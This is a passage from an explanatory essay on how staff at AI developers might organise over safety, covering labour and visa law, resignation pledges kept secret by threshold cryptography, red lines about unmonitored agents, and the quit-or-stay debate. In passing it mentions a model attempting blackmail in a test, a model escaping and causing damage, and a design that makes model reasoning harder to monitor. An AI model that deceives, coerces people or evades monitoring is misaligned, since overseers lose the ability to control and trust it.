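An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Joining a strike doesn't in itself break the terms of the visa, but being fired starts the 60-day period. A labour case can easily last longer than that, so a researcher might win reinstatement only after leaving the country. By April 2026 some highly skilled foreign workers were considering leaving because of changes to the visa programme, according to OnLabor. Colleagues can try to help, and the Board has ruled that the Act protected an employee who tried to get a former co-worker rehired after a change in immigration status, as SHRM reports.

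Confidentiality agreements can't block every report. A 2016 US law lets employees confidentially disclose trade secrets to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. It wouldn't protect a researcher who thought a model design was unwise and showed it to an outside expert who agreed.

The law on agreements that employees sign when they leave is less settled. In 2023 the Board restricted employers from offering severance pay in return for a broad promise not to criticise them, but Perkins Coie's *Labor Law Today* (2026) lists that decision among those the current Board is likely to revisit. The decision generally doesn't protect supervisors.

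The law also cannot quickly replace lost shares. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity when he refused OpenAI's exit agreement, and he kept it because of publicity, not a court ruling. An employee fired a month before a large block of shares vests may have to argue years later about what those shares would have been worth.

### Recognition in the UK

British law makes union recognition easier to win but gives the union fewer subjects to bargain over. When an employer refuses recognition, as Google did at DeepMind, the Central Arbitration Committee can order a ballot if at least 10 per cent of the workers the union seeks to represent are members. The union now needs only a simple majority of the votes cast. Previously, at least 40 per cent of all the workers in the group also had to vote yes.

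The committee can impose a bargaining procedure only on pay, hours and holidays, whereas a US union can also insist on talks about discipline and work rules. The US range of topics therefore suits safety staff better, if they ever reach the bargaining stage.

In Britain, firing someone for joining a lawful official strike is automatically unfair, but the union must first hold a ballot and give the employer notice. The dispute must also be mainly about the workers' own employment, not government policy or another company's conduct. A research strike that staff tried to conceal would fail the notice requirement, and a strike against military contracts could fail the requirement that the dispute be mainly about the workers' own employment.

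UK whistleblower law is broader than the American rules in that it protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, and that reporting it is in the public interest, even if nobody has broken the law. A contract can't cancel that protection, so a clause that forbids criticism of the employer can't lawfully stop a researcher from making such a report to the right body.

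### Do scarce researchers need the law?

The law may hardly matter to a dozen leading researchers acting together, since no company would want to fire them all. But OpenAI fired three safety researchers in one afternoon in October 2026, and their colleagues didn't walk out. Google fired at least 28 people over the 2024 sit-ins and kept the contract they were protesting. Neither case involved dozens of frontier researchers threatening to stop work together, so the argument has not really been tested.

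It also leaves out how such a group begins. Forty researchers may be too valuable to fire, but the company can manage without the one or two who first ask the others to sign. On Granovetter's account of thresholds, firing them may be enough to keep everyone else quiet. Legal protection would be most valuable at this stage. The Act does cover employees who approach colleagues about working conditions, but back pay several years later is of limited help.

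People in that position could start by asking for rules against retaliation, which has the firmest legal protection of the demands in the table. A written promise from the company not to punish anyone for raising concerns about its models would cover many of the subjects that the Act doesn't.

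## Plans for joint action, and the argument over quitting or staying

Most plans for joint action try to protect the people who first ask colleagues to sign something. None has a track record at a frontier developer yet, so the case for them rests on how they ought to work.

### A pledge to resign together

A post on the forum LessWrong describes a hypothetical researcher who joins a company because of its safety commitments, writes down a red line and tells their new boss about it. The boss seems to take it seriously, but a few months later the company crosses the line. One resignation probably won't change the company's course, and if the researcher stays, their next threat will be less believable.

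The post suggests a resignation pledge, in which many employees promise to resign together if the company crosses a red line. They would all sign the same text, because managers could deal with slightly different promises one at a time. An outside party would keep the names confidential and tell the employer only how many people had signed. Managers would then know roughly how many employees they might lose before they made a reckless decision.

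Signatories on work visas would need a new employer quickly if they resigned. US nonprofit research organisations can sponsor H-1B workers outside the annual cap, so the post proposes that nonprofits offer to hire people who resign, with grant-makers paying the legal bills. The jobs would have to be real, so if ten of forty signatories needed one at $250,000 a year, the nonprofits would have to find $2.5 million and useful work for ten people within weeks. A funder could guarantee the money in advance and would have to pay it only if the threat failed.

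### Keeping names hidden until enough people sign

With a law firm as the third party, the signing could go like this:

1. The organisers publish the text, a threshold of forty signatures and a closing date.
2. Each signatory proves to the firm that they work at the company, using a personal phone because the company may monitor its own devices.
3. The firm stores the name and announces only when the total passes ten, twenty and thirty. A running count could give someone away if it rose an hour after they had argued with their manager.
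4. If the fortieth person signs in time, the pledge takes effect. The signatories learn each other's names, and the employer learns the number.
5. If the closing date passes first, the firm destroys the names and nobody has promised anything.

The firm is the weak point, since somebody could hack it or a court could order it to hand over the list. The LessWrong post cites Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that contacts a lawyer only once enough people have named the same attacker. Cryptography can similarly keep a list of signatures locked until enough people have signed.

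If the threshold is two and the key that unlocks the names is the number 7, each signatory gets one point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as (1, 10) or (2, 13). Someone with only one point can draw a line through it at any angle, so the key could be any number. Two points fit only one line, which crosses the axis at 7. A threshold of three needs a parabola, which takes three points to fix, and a threshold of forty needs a curve that takes forty. Each signatory hands in their locked name and their point, and with a threshold of forty, nobody can read any of the names until forty people have signed.

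Real systems use enormous numbers, but they still need someone to hand out the points honestly and check that the signatories exist. Otherwise the company could sign up thirty-nine invented employees, wait for one real person to sign, and read that person's name.

Secrecy also weakens the threat. If forty people sign anonymously, managers can't tell whether they are the people who train the next model or recent recruits, and will hope they are recruits. The firm could report that, for example, at least fifteen signatories work on training, as long as that group is too large for anyone to guess who they are. Signatories whose names stay hidden can also quietly break the promise, which is a good reason to let them see each other's names at the end.

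### Where to draw the red line

The post's author admits that choosing the red line is the hard part. People won't give up millions of dollars in unvested equity because a model tried to blackmail someone in a test, and managers know this. Staff would surely resign after a model had escaped and done enormous damage, but by then resigning couldn't prevent anything. If the line is set somewhere between these two, an unwilling company will look for loopholes in the wording.

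Suppose the forty are worried about AI agents working unmonitored on the company's own systems. A promise to resign if the company "uses agents recklessly" would be too vague, for the reason Schelling gave. "We will resign if any agent runs without a monitor" is clear but far too strict, because somebody will eventually forget to switch a monitor on, and nobody will believe that forty people would quit over that.

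A third draft might say "if the company knowingly runs more than 100 agents for over a week without a monitor that alerts a person". That is serious enough to be believable, but the company could run 99 agents, restart them every six days, or send the alerts to somebody who is asleep. Because the draft says "knowingly", managers could also avoid triggering it by not asking whether the agents are monitored.

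A better draft would be:

> We will resign if the auditor reports that more than 5 per cent of agent-hours in any month ran without a working monitor, and the company does not fix this within 14 days. If the company ends the auditor's access, we will treat that as such a report.

Counting hours prevents evasion by restarting agents, and the auditor decides what "working" means. The 14 days give managers a way to back down. There are still gaps. A contractor could run the agents, the most dangerous ones could fall within the 5 per cent, and the damage might happen before the auditor finishes the report. Some people who would have signed the vague version will also dislike a detail in this one.

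Staff could also divide the threat into smaller ones, as Schelling advised. They might stop work for a day if the unmonitored share passed 5 per cent, and resign only if it passed 20 per cent. That way, they wouldn't have to pretend that an ordinary lapse was worth giving up their careers over.

### An organisation without a recognised union

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2026 for a looser organisation. He thinks two employees with a sign would be enough to start one, and that they could call it a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. It could act for its members without waiting for a vote or company recognition.

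He proposes that it press for careful procedures before the company fires anyone, with OpenAI's October dismissals in mind. It would also demand figures on how the company divides its compute and how fast AI is speeding up its own research, and hold the company to what it promised in September about evaluators. He suggests automated research as the first campaign, because it threatens researchers' jobs and might attract colleagues who don't worry about AI safety.

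Events at Meta suggest that workers do organize over a grievance that affects them directly. More than 1,600 workers signed a petition in the spring of 2026 against the company's use of their computer activity to train AI models, Bansal reports. A worker in London changed their name on internal platforms to "Union Rep" and began signing up colleagues. Until recently, those colleagues had mostly accepted the risk of layoffs as fair in return for high pay.

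Alexander's most ambitious idea is an agreement between staff of rival companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers say they must build the looped transformer, the design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because otherwise Anthropic will build it first. OpenAI's organisers could ask their friends at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If the friends said yes, both companies could leave the design alone without fearing that the other would build it.

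In the earlier model's terms, the agreement lowers C, the company's cost of giving in. Suppose giving up the design would cost OpenAI $100 million, $80 million of it from losing ground to Anthropic. The forty researchers' threat has an expected cost to the company of $30 million, which is too little to make it give in. If Anthropic's staff reliably stop their own company from using the design, OpenAI's cost of giving it up falls to $20 million and the same threat is enough.

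But each group would have to take the other's word, because a model's design is a trade secret that neither may show to a rival. Alexander accepts that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the design, but hopes the agreement would give the industry a standard or governments a starting point for a pause.

He also accepts that such agreements might be illegal, but thinks AI could overtake people before a court case ended. Companies seem to take the legal risk more seriously. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that, according to two people, developers feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. Staff considering a similar agreement would want legal advice first.

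Alexander thinks an organisation could also make a sincere company's promises more believable. In the earlier example, once staff had access to the log, there was a 50 per cent chance that they would act on a breach they discovered, and the expected penalty for breaking a promise was $80 million. If an organisation raised that chance to 90 per cent, the expected penalty would be $144 million. A sincere company never expects to pay it, and rivals and regulators can take its promise more seriously. This only works if the organisation is willing to embarrass the company, so executives who want the benefit should not try to run it.

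### Whether a formal union is realistic

The LessWrong post preferred a pledge because its author doubted that a union could work. The post argued that US unions can't force companies to negotiate over business strategy, that many team leaders can't join, and that few researchers on visas would risk a strike. Matt Bruenig, an American labour lawyer, disagreed with most of this in a thread on X, and the author now thinks a union is possible.

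One commenter pointed out that union contracts elsewhere already deal with several of the obstacles. They can require a good reason for dismissal, guarantee notice and severance pay, provide help with immigration problems and let shares keep vesting during a strike. Such terms would make a threat more believable because staff would have less to lose by carrying it out. But the union has to win the contract first, and there may not be time, since another commenter had heard that AI might be improving itself within nine months. Staff who can't wait for a contract could start with a pledge or a council and ask for these terms along the way.

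The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, founded in September, supports employees interested in organising and is looking into other ways for them to act together. For those who would rather blow the whistle or resign, Alexander recommends Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers confidential legal advice.

He warns that people acting alone tend to make mistakes. Companies check how often each employee opened a document that later leaked, on the theory that someone agonising over whether to leak it will open it repeatedly. They can also guess who a whistleblower is if that person complained internally first. Psst's lawyers may suggest threatening to resign before actually resigning, which some employees hadn't realised was an option.

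### Objections to acting together

Staff may not agree about the danger. A commenter on a forum post proposing unions thought it far from obvious that AI workers wanted more caution than their bosses, and worried that a union could lobby against safety laws. The post's author replied that a company would be more cautious if its managers had to bargain with a union than if they decided alone. That holds if the union can only block things, but not if it can also push for faster growth or for the return of a chief executive whom the board has dismissed. A pledge is safer in this respect than a permanent union, because everyone who signs has agreed to one specific demand and the signatures can't serve any other purpose.

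Organising may also damage relations with managers who already supported the staff. A head of research who has been arguing for a monitor may feel ambushed by a letter demanding one, and may share the next bad test result with fewer people. Staff can reduce the damage by warning such managers beforehand and giving them the credit if the company agrees.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, is more optimistic about open conflict. His *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* says that pressure from staff, journalists and advocates has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He thinks this is partly because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because managers fear that staff will decide they work for the bad guys. If he is right, a sympathetic manager may also be able to cite staff pressure when arguing with the finance department.

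The objection that less careful companies will gain is harder to answer. Worried staff are concentrated at some developers, above all Anthropic, if the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are a guide, so joint action would be strongest where managers are already most sympathetic. In the forum debate *AI pause will likely backfire*, one contributor argued that a company that stops alone probably fails to slow the race and hands an advantage to the least responsible developers. Agreements between staff of rival companies are meant to solve this, but staff at xAI and DeepSeek would probably be the last to join one. Requests that hardly slow the company down, such as letting in auditors, largely avoid the problem.

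Employees also have no public mandate, and their wealth and opinions differ from most people's. Supporters can answer that executives have no mandate either, and that companies use their own influence freely. Wiblin criticises Anthropic for privately circulating a draft federal bill under which a government order to stop training a model would need a judge's approval and expire after 45 days. The bill would also bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents.

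This answer best justifies demands that give power to people with a mandate, such as demands that the company publish the bills it drafts or give regulators its test results. It is weaker when staff decide among themselves how fast the world should get advanced AI, because they are then taking that power for themselves, even if they decide wisely.

### The case for quitting, and "Against SURA"

All these plans assume that worried staff should stay at the company. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an older forum post, told them to resign at once and supplied a resignation email. One commenter disagreed, despite thinking AI would more likely than not kill everyone. He or she argued that the company would replace the researcher with somebody almost as skilled who cared far less about the danger, so it was better to stay until many colleagues were ready to demand a pause. When somebody else suggested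 a strike, the first commenter answered that strikers would just get fired, but that a strike might accomplish something in a year or two.

The argument that a researcher who quits will just be replaced is weaker than it looks. Companies usually hire the person they think is better than the next candidate. If a researcher is hard to replace, resigning slows the company down now, while one who is easy to replace won't have much leverage later by staying, unless they act with others.

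Someone who resigns can also tell the public something it didn't know. In *The Singularity Paradox*, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero says relatives and non-technical friends contacted him about Jacob Coxon's resignation post. But few people who resign get that much attention, and the tenth person to give the same warning will probably get less than Coxon did.

Staff who stay often reason, as Fortune describes it, that no rival will act as responsibly, so their own company has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. They can also check whether the company keeps its promises, help an auditor and stop a bad decision before anyone outside hears of it. But after years among colleagues who think the risk is acceptable, they may come to agree without having heard a good argument for it.

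Scott Alexander argued for staying in a post called "Against SURA". SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for a view he thought had become the consensus among the online communities most worried about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. On this view, companies and countries that take the danger seriously should stop even if their rivals carry on, and employees who take it seriously should quit, whether they work on safety or capabilities and even if their company is better than its competitors.

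According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander describes two plans. Plan A is a global pause, which he supports but doesn't expect. Plan C is for a future without a pause, where the outcome depends largely on having people inside the leading companies who understand the danger. If those people all resign to make a pause more likely, they won't be inside the companies if it doesn't happen.

Mowshowitz accepts what he sees as Alexander's strongest point, that a pause may well not happen and the fallback matters. He disagrees about what this means for any one person. Plan C would suffer if every worried employee left, but the effect of a few more resignations is much less clear and could even be good. He also thinks it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, and that "someone else would do it" is no excuse. He denies that SURA is anything like a consensus.

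Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He describes it as a plan for the good companies to race ahead, build the dangerous system first and use their lead to make it safe. He considers this functionally the same as cruder calls for America to win, because both are arguments for the right people to go faster. He says he has only medium confidence in his view.

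Much of the disagreement is about how likely Plan C is to succeed. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander gave a really good version of the plan a better than 90 per cent chance. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it was wild to expect one side to solve the problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Someone who agrees with Alexander has a strong reason to stay and improve the plan, while someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent would mostly be contributing to a disaster by staying. Neither figure is based on measurement, so a researcher who is unsure has to decide whether to stay without knowing which is closer to the truth.

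Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its capabilities research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. He thinks this could be easier than promising to pause if others do, because such a promise makes a company act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. Staff could demand such a pause without asking their employer to leave the AI race permanently.

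### Threatening to leave on a condition

Someone who makes a conditional threat stays for now, but tells the company what would make them go.

| | Quit now | Stay without conditions | Stay and name a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for the company | Stops | Continues | Continues unless the company refuses |
| Access to information | Lost | Kept | Kept, unless managers grow wary |
| Reason for managers to change course | Bad publicity, fear of more departures | Persuasion | The loss they would avoid by agreeing |
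| Main danger | The company carries on without them | They never find the right moment to object | They don't leave when the time comes |

Threatening to resign doesn't settle the argument about complicity, because the employee keeps working in the meantime. A capabilities researcher who waits a year for the company to cross a red line has helped it for another year. A deadline limits this help. For example, a researcher might give the company until 1 March to install the monitor and agree to leave by the end of March if it hasn't.

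Staff can also make it harder to talk themselves out of resigning later. While they are calm, they can write down what would make them resign and give it to a friend outside the company, who will ask about it on an agreed date. They can save six months of living expenses and find out how many shares they would lose by leaving. These preparations make a threat to resign more believable, and they are useful even to someone who never tells their manager about the plan.

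A conditional threat to resign is a poor choice for someone the managers would be glad to lose, although that person might still have something important to tell the public. A researcher whose company has already crossed their red line can no longer use that line as a condition. They can draw a new one, but should ask themselves why they would keep to it this time.
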